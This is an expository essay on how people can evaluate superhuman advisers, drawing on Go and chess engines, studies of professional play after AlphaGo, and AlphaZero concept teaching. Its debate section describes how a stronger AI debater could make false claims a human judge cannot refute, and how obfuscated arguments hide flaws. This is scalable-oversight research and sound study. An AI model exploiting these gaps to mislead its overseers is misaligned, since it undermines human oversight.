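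*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (Lackey 2021) discusses experts who abuse the trust people place in them. A follower who has given up his own reasons has little means of noticing the abuse. A Go player who has given up his own reasons would also miss an engine's blunders, even if the engine is not designed to deceive him. Hexsel defends a narrower Preemption Thesis, which allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it does not leave people defenceless against predatory experts. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) also defends an account of authority against Lackey's criticisms. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people would still have towards better-informed agents if the Preemption Thesis were false.

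A player who has to move can follow the engine's advice and still doubt it, so much of the dispute is about what he should believe rather than what he should do. Overriding the engine is easiest to defend when he can verify his reason on the board and the engine has a record of playing such positions badly.

Raz also limits authority to matters in which "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself" (quoted in McBride). An amateur who enjoys working out his own moves may therefore have good reason to ignore a better move suggested to him. That reason is weaker when other people bear the consequences of a decision.

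### Checking a move and finding one

If a judge could check each recommendation, he would not need to trust the adviser. Some problems allow this. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a competent reader can then check line by line. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP for the class in which it can quickly check the evidence for a positive answer.

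A good Go move comes with no such evidence. The move is good if, for every reply, there is a follow-up that works against every further reply, and so on to the end of the game. A single line of play shows only one of these sequences, and a judge who is told the first move still has far too many to search. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that nobody can judge a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

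In *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an n × n board is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that such problems have no short evidence that a computer could quickly check.

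Wolfe proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that even endgames can be this hard when safe stones separate the areas of play and each area is fairly simple by itself. Wolfe also reports a proof that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially in the worst case. That result depends on the rules, as the survey *Go Complexities* points out. All these theorems concern the hardest positions on boards of unlimited size, so they don't show how hard a typical position on a 19 × 19 board is.

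A weaker player can check some moves completely. If a fight lasts six moves with two sensible choices at each, he has 64 lines to read, but with ten choices at each he would have a million. This helps explain why critics of AlphaGo's moves did better when they could name a refutation than when they relied on a general rule. A judge may therefore deserve a veto over short, forced sequences, where he can read every line, long before he deserves one on questions of influence and balance.

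### Debate between two advisers

A second adviser can do some of the checking. Irving and his co-authors proposed a scheme in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to assess only the point at which neither side has a further answer, rather than compare everything about the two places. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a debate, and Irving and colleagues treat this as a question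 for experiments to settle.

Go illustrates how one line of argument can stand in for a whole tree of possible arguments. A novice can't judge AlphaZero's move, but a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, the first copy can answer, and they can continue until the novice counts the score. Since the second copy was trying to win, it would have played a refutation of the move if it had found one. The score is therefore evidence about all the lines the copies didn't play, provided they were strong enough to find the best ones.

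The same idea can be stated mathematically. Let H be a judge who can assess a statement quickly but, without help, can answer only the questions in P. If an adviser can supply evidence x, H can also answer questions in NP, where the answer to a question q is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x) is true. If a critic can then reply with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every", as each turn does in Go. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer to any question in PSPACE, which includes Go with a limit on the length of the game.

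Perfect debaters do not exist, and later work has weakened the theory's assumptions about them. The original scheme assumed that the honest side could simulate an exponential number of computing steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which a polynomial number is enough.

The judge may also have very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other picks one step that they say is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s elementary steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

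A player could test his own objection in this way by asking the engine what is wrong with the move he prefers, playing out its answer and looking for a reply. A clear refutation resolves the question. When the difference between the two moves is small, playing them out is much less conclusive, because the results of imperfect players vary. If one move wins 52% of games and the other 50%, he would need about 5,000 games from each position for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. A single game also doesn't show him where it was decided. Irving and his co-authors note that an amateur can easily see who won but can't easily say which moves were mistakes.

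Debate also needs opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger debater may make false claims that the other cannot refute. Two copies of one engine are equally strong but have the same blind spots. If neither sees the refutation of a bad move, the game continues as if there were none. Human judges tend to accept arguments that fit what they already believe. A debate also follows a single line of argument, while some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence together.

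Sometimes even well-matched debaters cannot find the flaw in an argument. Suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the candidates for its smaller factor into a thousand ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. His opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but she cannot say which range contains the factor, because factoring such a large number is extremely slow. After trials with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They had no solution at the time, according to BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio edition of their post.

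*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also uses primality as its example and proposes a partial remedy, in which the opponent assigns a probability to each claim and doesn't have to name the false one. An honest adviser can cause similar trouble unintentionally. A professional may sense that an engine's plan is bad but be unable to name the move that spoils it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a judge can reach the correct verdict on the main question and still learn false or unbalanced things along the way.

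### Testing an adviser by its forecasts

A Go engine's win rates are forecasts, so a player can compare them with results. The usual test is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when he gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure he uses. An engine passes if the sides it gives a 70% chance win about 70% of the time, and likewise for its other figures. Calibration alone doesn't prove knowledge. In games between equal players, an engine that gave each side 50% in every position would be well calibrated, but its win rates wouldn't help a player choose a move.

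The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can become well calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. He needs only his own record. Suppose it has rained too often on the days when he said 60% and too seldom on the days when he said 70%. He then chooses between the two figures at random, with odds that depend on the size of the past errors. The errors tend to cancel over time, even against an opponent who chooses the weather and knows his method but cannot foresee his random choices.

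Other tests have the same weakness. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Sandroni and Olszewski let an expert submit any theory about how the data arise. They show that, for any fixed number of periods, an ignorant expert can avoid being discredited by any test that is unlikely to reject a true theory.

The reason comes from game theory. The test can be treated as a contest between the expert, who submits a theory, and nature, which produces the data. If the expert knew the odds with which nature chose the data, he could submit those odds as his theory and would very probably pass. The minimax theorem, a result about contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that even without knowing the odds, he can pick a theory at random in a way that will very probably pass, whatever data nature produces.

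Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) report in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that there are tests an ignorant expert cannot pass, but that these tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet observed. For example, a tester might ask what the expert would forecast for Thursday if it rained on Wednesday, and what he would forecast if it did not. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that ignorant experts cannot manipulate.

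Limiting the theories that an expert may submit also helps. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the theory must be learnable from data. The expert must also name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction.

Comparing rival experts is simpler than testing one alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that the impossibility disappears when one of two experts knows the true probabilities. An ignorant expert can protect himself against any outcome, but not against a rival who knows those probabilities. A test based on the two experts' reputations then identifies the informed one in a fixed, finite time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein stress that this test needs no predictions about events that never happened.

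Two experts can naturally be compared by multiplying together the probabilities each gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event occurs 80% of the time, and one expert forecasts 80% while the other forecasts 50%. After about 24 typical trials, the first expert's product will be about 100 times the other's. If their forecasts were 52% and 50%, the comparison would take thousands of trials. The test would favour one expert even if neither knew the truth, so winning it would be little evidence that an expert did.

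Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, test whether each expert is calibrated given what the others have forecast. With two experts forecasting rain, for example, they look separately at the days on which the first said 70% and the second said 40%. If it rains on 70% of those days, the second expert's forecast added no information to the first's. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do.

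A player can test his objections to an engine in the same way. He collects positions, each from a different game, in which the engine gives Black a 70% chance of winning and he would give 40%, and has strong players or engines finish the games. If Black wins about 70% of them, his doubts carried no information. If Black wins about 55%, he has noticed something that the engine's estimate leaves out, but has overestimated its importance. With 100 positions the standard error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell these results apart. With 25 it is about 10, so a result of 55% could easily be luck.

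## Game records: how professional play changed after AI

Because tournament players can't consult an engine during a game, records of professional games can help show what players have learned. Three studies have used engines to evaluate professionals' moves from before and after 2016. The largest covered nearly six million moves, and all three found that professionals now play better openings. It is harder to establish whether they understand more or have simply memorised better moves.

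### Watching a program and questioning one

For a year and a half after the match in Seoul, players could study AlphaGo's superhuman moves but couldn't use the program to analyze them. They had its games against Lee Sedol and other professionals and, from May 2017, 50 games it had played against itself. They argued about what the moves were for but had no way to resolve the question. The free engine Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017. With a display program such as Lizzie, a player could set up any position and see several candidate moves, each with a win rate and an expected continuation. The player could also try a different move and see how the engine would respond.

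Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared professional play before AlphaGo, between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, and after Leela Zero. They collected 1,357,523 moves from games between Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The Human-AI Gap is the difference between these estimates. If they are 54% for the engine's move and 51% for the player's, the gap is 3 percentage points. If the player chose the same move as the engine, the gap is zero. The average gap was about 3.5 points and the median was 1.7, so a minority of poor moves accounts for much of the average.

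The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, but it fell markedly once players had Leela Zero and similar engines. The improvement came in moves 1 to 50. For moves 51 to 140, the curves from before and after the engines became available overlap. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) specify in a later version of the study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, that they count each player's own moves, so the first 50 take the game to about move 100, nearly halfway through an average professional game of 216 moves.

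A change over time could have other causes, so the team also looked for professionals who had lacked access to the engines. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players in service could enter at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with engines. Among those who were serving when the programs appeared and went without them for at least six months, the gap did not change significantly. After October 2017, players with access improved by 0.28 points more than those without (standard error 0.09).

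Military service also takes away ordinary practice, which might explain the difference. To check, Shin and colleagues compared players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, with players who did not. The difference was 0.08 points with a standard error of 0.09, so service alone had no clear effect on move quality. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that lost practice explains part of the later difference.

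The military comparison supports the claim that access to engines helped, but gives little evidence about whether players had learned anything from AlphaGo's moves alone. For the period between AlphaGo's win and Leela Zero's release, the estimated benefit was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of 0.28, the same as in the later period. The case that players learned little from the moves alone therefore rests mainly on the flat trend before October 2017.

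Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals improved only when they could see the AI's "reasoning processes". That overstates what players saw, since the engine displays numbers and continuations, not reasons. In October 2017, players became able both to query the engine and to generate as many superhuman games as they liked, instead of sharing a small published collection. They had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. Game records can't separate these explanations for the improvement.

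Karlsson, in an essay on the findings, doubts that players learn much from the displayed continuations. In online forums, he saw players use Lizzie mainly to find the moves where their win rate dropped sharply, so they could work on their biggest mistakes. A mid-level amateur dan player replied that these forums consist mostly of beginners and casual players, whose habits don't show how strong players study. A commenter in the same discussion suggests instead that players improve by absorbing huge amounts of concrete play, without learning general principles.

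The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, seems to do some of each. In interviews from 2019 and 2021, he said that he looked at the engine's suggestions, reviewed other positions and used the engine to predict opponents' early moves. He also said that a fall in win rate from 60% to 40% was the sign of an error, and that the old practice of replaying games and discussing them with other players had become almost meaningless.

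### How much better the openings became

The largest study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), evaluated 5,857,513 moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, about 58 billion in all. The team scored every move with a Decision Quality Index, which is 100% minus the win rate the move loses compared with the engine's best move. If the best move wins 55% of the time and the player's choice 52%, the score is 97%.

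The index stayed almost flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The team controlled for differences between players, so the rise doesn't simply reflect stronger players replacing weaker ones. In their main regression, ordinary moves scored 0.60 percentage points higher after superhuman AI appeared than before.

A gain of 0.60 percentage points on each of a player's first 30 moves adds up to 18 percentage points, which is worth roughly one point of territory or a little more. This conversion relies on *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a 2025 critique by a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale. He reports that his engine gives White a 60% chance of winning on an empty board with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point is worth about 16 percentage points in an even position. The true figure depends on the engine and the position. The gain is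 small next to the 18.5 points that a two-stone handicap is worth, but it could still decide a close game between professionals.

All these studies judge moves by an engine's standard, and players have been learning from similar engines. Professionals' scores would therefore have risen even if they had only copied the engines' style without playing better. Some evidence suggests that they did improve. In the Korean games, moves by the eventual winners had an average gap of 3.43 points, compared with 3.88 for the losers, so the measure is related to winning, though weakly. The improvement also appears whether KataGo or Leela Zero does the scoring, but this is limited support because two such similar engines may favor the same moves.

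Tuesdaybornwhale raises a separate objection, that the same mistake changes the win rate more in the opening than in a game one side has nearly won. In a close game, a one-point mistake can lower a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, but a player whose chance is already down to 10% can't lose 15 more. *PGD* (2022), a large collection of professional games with engine evaluations, also measures mistakes in points of score. The points lost to mistakes fell after AlphaGo too, so the improvement isn't just an effect of measuring in win rates.

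### Who gained most

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, accepted by *Strategic Management Journal*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) asked which professionals benefited from AI. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves, 15 by each player, of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, for a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. They date the arrival of superhuman engines to February 2017, when Leela, the predecessor of Leela Zero, began using a method like AlphaGo's.

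Before that date, professionals gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points per move against the engine's best choice. Afterwards they gave up 0.76 points less, an improvement of about 30%. The timing differs somewhat from the Korean study, in which players improved only after October. But Choi and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release, growing to about 1.3 by the end of 2019. They fitted a straight line to the whole period after February, so their estimate can't show whether most of the learning began in February or in October.

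Other comparisons make it more plausible that strong engines were responsible. Move quality did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than the best professionals, so more practice against a computer was probably not enough to improve play. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. But these countries also differ in training and tournaments, and nobody recorded which professionals used an engine or for how long.

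Players who were under 27 when Leela's update appeared improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference isn't the full effect of AI, because the older players also had access to engines. They suggest that younger people may trust algorithms more and find new technology easier to use. Young professionals may also have had more time to study or fewer old habits to unlearn, but it isn't possible to tell from game records which of these reasons mattered.

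Weaker professionals improved slightly more than stronger ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The average loss per move fell by up to 49% among players in the bottom fifth and by up to 45% among those in the top tenth. Much of the improvement came from avoiding large mistakes. The number of opening moves that lowered a player's win rate by 10 points or more fell by about a third, and the largest drop in a typical opening shrank by 22%.

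Better openings led to some extra wins for younger players. They won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points and attribute about a fifth of it to better opening moves. The rest must have another source, such as better play later in the game.

Their regressions also show how much of an opening advantage human players keep. Based on the engine's estimates, playing an average of one percentage point better on each of 15 moves should raise a player's chance of winning by 15 points. In actual games, it was associated with an increase of only 2.6 points. That figure may be too low, because it doesn't account for how well the opponent opened in the same game. But professionals make larger mistakes later on, which can easily wipe out a small early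 lead. If each one-point improvement adds 2.6 points, the average gain of 0.76 points per move would yield roughly two extra wins in 100 games against an opponent who hadn't improved.

The benefit also faded as games went on. Younger players' gain over older ones averaged 0.20 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves of a game but only 0.05 over the first 180. Since each player makes half the moves, a young player gained about 3 points over his first 15 moves and about 1.5 over his next 75. Those later moves gained him roughly 0.02 points each, a tenth of the benefit per move in the opening.

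Choi and colleagues suggest that engines helped most in the opening because players there face the most possible moves and the most uncertainty. Openings also repeat from game to game more than later fights do, so moves that players studied at home are more likely to be useful again. This repetition would make the improvement largest in the opening even if players had learned little they could apply elsewhere.

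### Whether novelty caused the gain

The title of the 2023 study credits the improvement to novelty. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. For example, if the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. They subtracted its number from 60, so a higher score means an earlier departure from known play.

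Before AI, novel moves came later and later in the game, as expected when a growing archive gives each new game more predecessors to repeat. After 2016 the trend reversed sharply, and players began to leave recorded sequences earlier.

The team then tested whether novel moves had improved more than others. Their regression compares moves at the same point in the game and allows for differences between players. Taking ordinary moves before AI as zero, its coefficients give the following average scores, in percentage points of win rate:

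| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.51 | +1.11 |

Novel moves improved by 0.51 points more than ordinary ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. Before AI, the move that left known play was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and after AI it was still 0.09 points worse.

The extra improvement in novel moves can't directly account for much of the overall gain. Each game has only one novel move, by definition, so novel moves make up about one in 60 of those analysed. Averaged over all 60, their extra 0.51 points account for less than 0.01 of the total gain of about 0.6. Novelty could still have mattered indirectly if it led to positions in which both players chose better moves. The regression doesn't test this, because it counts every move after the novel one as ordinary.

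A simpler explanation is that players learned better moves from engines, and many of those moves had never appeared in professional games. The engines would then have caused both the improvement and the novelty, rather than novelty causing the improvement. This also explains why novel moves became less damaging, since players could check them at home before trying them in a tournament.

The stronger claim would require evidence that players who became more adventurous improved more than those who studied the engine just as diligently but kept to known openings. Shin and colleagues list as an open question whether AI increased novelty and novelty then increased decision quality. In the abstract, they write only that novel moves "may have improved" decisions, which fits the evidence better than the title does.

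### Memory or understanding

A lower Human-AI Gap doesn't prove that a player understands more. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game, and she confessed two months later. Shin and colleagues report that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her 51 others. They present the case as evidence that their measure can detect cheating. It also shows that copying an engine lowers the gap without any learning, and copying its moves from memory would lower it too.

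In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether memorisation could explain their results. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's top choice, about 40% of the total. If players had only memorised the engine's best moves, the remaining moves should not have improved, but they did. Tuesdaybornwhale objects that an early position often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and that strong players know how the engine rates many of them. A player can play the engine's third-ranked move from memory, and it will stay in the sample as if he had found it himself.

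The team also divided the opening into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained, so players could not have memorised the best move from those games. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still improved, as did that of the first 20 moves.

Here tuesdaybornwhale's objection is especially strong. Go players rarely memorise whole-board positions. They memorise joseki, standard sequences for one corner or side, which hardly affect one another early in the game. At move 7, one of his own practice games reached a position that was not in an online database of 80,000 games, but he had memorised every move either player made through move 36 in its local setting.

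A player who has memorised only ten corner patterns can keep reaching positions that nobody has recorded. If each of the four corners can hold any of the ten, there are 10,000 combinations, before allowing for the order of the moves.

Another test used replies made just after an opponent first departed from the engine's best line. These replies also improved, even though a player who had memorised only that line would have had to work them out himself. But the opponent's move is often another standard one with a standard answer, so the player may still be relying on memory.

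The remaining two tests concerned novelty. In the first, Shin and colleagues removed the novel moves that matched the engine's first choice and found that games after AI still departed from known play earlier. This has the same weakness as removing matching moves from the quality analysis, since a remaining novel move may be another move the engine rates highly. In the second, they had an engine play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the data and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived. If players were repeating whole sequences from the engine, many of their supposedly novel moves should now have had a precedent, but the trend hardly changed. However, at 60 moves a game, the added moves amount to only about 10,000 openings, and memorised corner patterns would still combine into sequences missing from that sample.

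Together the tests make it unlikely that professionals improved by memorising whole games or a single best line, but they may have memorised many local patterns and the engine's evaluations of them. Tuesdaybornwhale thinks they did, and adds that the first 60 moves rarely decide a game and require only five to ten real decisions. He concludes that engines have had a minimal effect on human performance.

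That conclusion goes too far, because a player who has memorised ten corner patterns must still choose one that suits the rest of the board, and choosing better is a real improvement in judgement. His claim that play has not improved after move 60 also depends on how one counts moves. In the Korean study, the gain extended through each player's first 50 moves, or to about move 100 of the game. In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues report gains only up to move 50 of the game. The studies differ on where the improvement ends, but neither shows a gain in the second half of the game.

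Measuring mistakes by win rate could also partly hide a real gain in the middle game. If both players now open better, they may reach the middle game with the score closer than before. A one-point mistake then lowers a player's win rate more than it would in a lopsided game, so players could lose fewer points per mistake and still appear not to have improved. Nobody has shown that this happened, and finding out would require a study of points lost at each stage. The evidence that professionals now handle unfamiliar fights better is therefore weak, but they may still have learned something.

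How someone studies probably matters as much as whether he has an engine. Tuesdaybornwhale knows players who have clearly used AI to improve. He also met an amateur who had reached the top rank on a Go server and credited AI with his progress, but turned out to be cheating in every game. In his experience, it is always tempting to stop thinking while the engine is running. A player who does sees excellent moves but gets little practice finding them.

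### Whether players now play alike

If professionals all study with similar engines, they might come to play alike. *PGD* reports that professionals matched AI's recommended moves much more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. The match rate rose far more slowly for later moves, because those are harder to imitate. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) finds the same pattern in another annotated collection. Among the players studied by Choi and colleagues, younger players increased their use of the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points more than older players did, but their use of its top five choices by only 1.8 points more. The younger players seem to have learned the first choice in particular, as one would expect if they were copying it.

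These results show that players have become more like the engines, but not necessarily more like one another. Suppose an engine rates ten opening moves as almost equal, and professionals had previously used only three of them. Players who followed the engine could then become more varied while matching its ratings more closely. The earlier departures from known play are only weak evidence of this, since they measure difference from past play rather than variety among current players.

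A direct test would take positions that occur often both before and after 2016 and count how many different moves professionals chose in each. It would need equal numbers of games from the two periods, because a larger sample will contain more variety by chance. Neither data set includes such a test, and Shin and colleagues leave changes in style to future research.

If professionals' judgements have become more alike, their agreement is weaker evidence that a surprising move is good. There would also be fewer independent critics to catch a mistake shared by the engines, so such a mistake could spread through the profession.

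### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three official games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap and won two of them. The Korea Baduk Association organised the match, and The Korea Economic Daily hosted it. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers wanted to show that AI can help humans learn to play better. Shin Jin-seo was a natural choice because AI has strongly influenced his approach to the game.

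Live in the Future reports that, besides the handicap stones, he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. Go Magic describes the combination as an attempt to give each side a roughly equal chance. An even game would have been far harder, so a win under these conditions doesn't show that a human has caught up with the engine.

He lost the first game, on 17 July. The engine's 99% estimate for a two-stone start assumes that both sides play at engine strength, and even the best human has many moves in which to lose an 18-point lead. If 99% had been his real chance of winning each game, the probability of losing at least one of three would have been only 3%.

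In the second game Shin Jin-seo used the flying knife, a corner joseki so complicated that some variations run for more than 50 moves. Professionals study it with engines and memorise its main lines. By one account, he chose a variation that filled about a quarter of the board and left the two sides equal in that area. The equal result suited him because he kept his lead from the handicap and KataGo had less of the board left on which to win it back.

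This was an intelligent use of memorised advice. In the corner he could rely on moves that engines had tested, so he had fewer decisions to make against a stronger opponent. He still needed judgement to choose that sequence for a handicap game, and he then had to play the other three quarters of the board without memorised moves. The game is therefore hard to classify as either copying or understanding.

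Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, according to 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, a news aggregator's summary. That is about seven points less than his initial lead of about 18 points, but the difference may understate how much stronger KataGo was over the whole game, because an engine that is losing may take risks that lose it more points.

Three games are also too few to measure his strength under these conditions. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 22% of the time, and a player with a 70% chance would about 78% of the time. With two wins from three, a standard 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning each game runs from about 9% to 99%.

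A longer match would give a better estimate of Shin Jin-seo's strength but still wouldn't show how much of it he owes to AI. He might have won with two stones through talent and traditional study alone. Measuring AI's contribution would require a baseline, such as results from comparable professionals who had not studied with engines and who played the same version of KataGo with the same handicap and time limits. The earlier losses by professionals with four stones can't serve as that baseline, since the players and conditions may have differed. The match is encouraging for players who want to learn from engines, but the millions of moves in the game records are much stronger evidence that players do learn from them.

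## Experiments: teaching strong players and advising weaker ones

Game records show that professionals improved after engines arrived, but not how much they understood. In an experiment, a researcher can choose what people see and then test them on positions they have never seen. Most such experiments use chess, where engines have also been superhuman for years. Some test whether people can learn an idea that only a machine had used. Others test whether people can pick the better advice on a problem they can't solve themselves. Someone may be good at one and bad at the other.

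### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess version of AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first appeared in October 2023 as a preprint titled *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the idea.

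To decide which layers to search, the team passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent dimensions the activations for each set spanned. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the layer that proposes moves, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the human ones, so the network seems to represent something in its own games that is absent from human play. The count doesn't show that the extra dimensions are useful.

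The weights come from comparing lines of play. AlphaZero's search produces a line it chose and others it rejected. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers for a position in the chosen line, z⁻ the list for the position at the same depth in a rejected line, and v the weights. The method finds the v with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, (3, 1) after the chosen move and (1, 2) after the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the first number gives scores of 3 and 1, which satisfies the condition, while putting it all on the second gives 1 and 2, which doesn't. Real layers have thousands of numbers, so many sets of weights satisfy any one comparison. To narrow the choice, the team added rejected lines that branch off a move or two later. For ideas about preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

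The researchers looked for ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas that the program learned late in its training.

The method yields many candidate ideas, and most are useless or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions showing an idea. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They counted an idea as teachable if its positions improved the student faster than the random ones did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

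They then tested each idea for novelty by trying to rebuild its set of weights, first from the main dimensions of human games and then from those of AlphaZero's games. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's dimensions gave the closer match no matter how many dimensions were used. This removed 27.1% of the ideas that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

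Schut and colleagues acknowledge that an idea can pass the novelty test and still consist of familiar parts. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from humans mainly in when it applies known principles and how it combines them. They also found the ideas hard to put into words without oversimplifying, so they taught entirely through examples.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in 12 or 16 puzzles, which covered three or four ideas with four puzzles each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it expected. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The puzzles had no labels showing which idea they illustrated.

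In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first and retreated to e3 after a black pawn attacked it. The detour draws the pawn to h6 and weakens the shelter around Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is not. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

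All four players did better in the final test:

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have improved by remembering particular moves, an explanation that is hard to rule out from game records.

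The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Results improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. If they calculated that error across the 13 ideas, it is too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

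The study also had no control group, so it can't show what caused the improvement. The first round may have taught the players to expect strange, quiet moves, regardless of the ideas behind them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly look for hidden ideas. Luck may also have contributed, since a player who solves nothing in the first round can't do worse in the second, and the player with the lowest first score gained most. The team divided the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but a player could still have received an easier final set by chance.

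A suitable control would have copied the study's own test of the student network. One group of grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, and another its solutions to positions that share an idea. If both groups improved equally, the grandmasters would have learned only what kinds of moves AlphaZero generally plays. The scoring has a related weakness. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player chooses AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who learned to predict the program would score better even if he didn't see why its moves were good.

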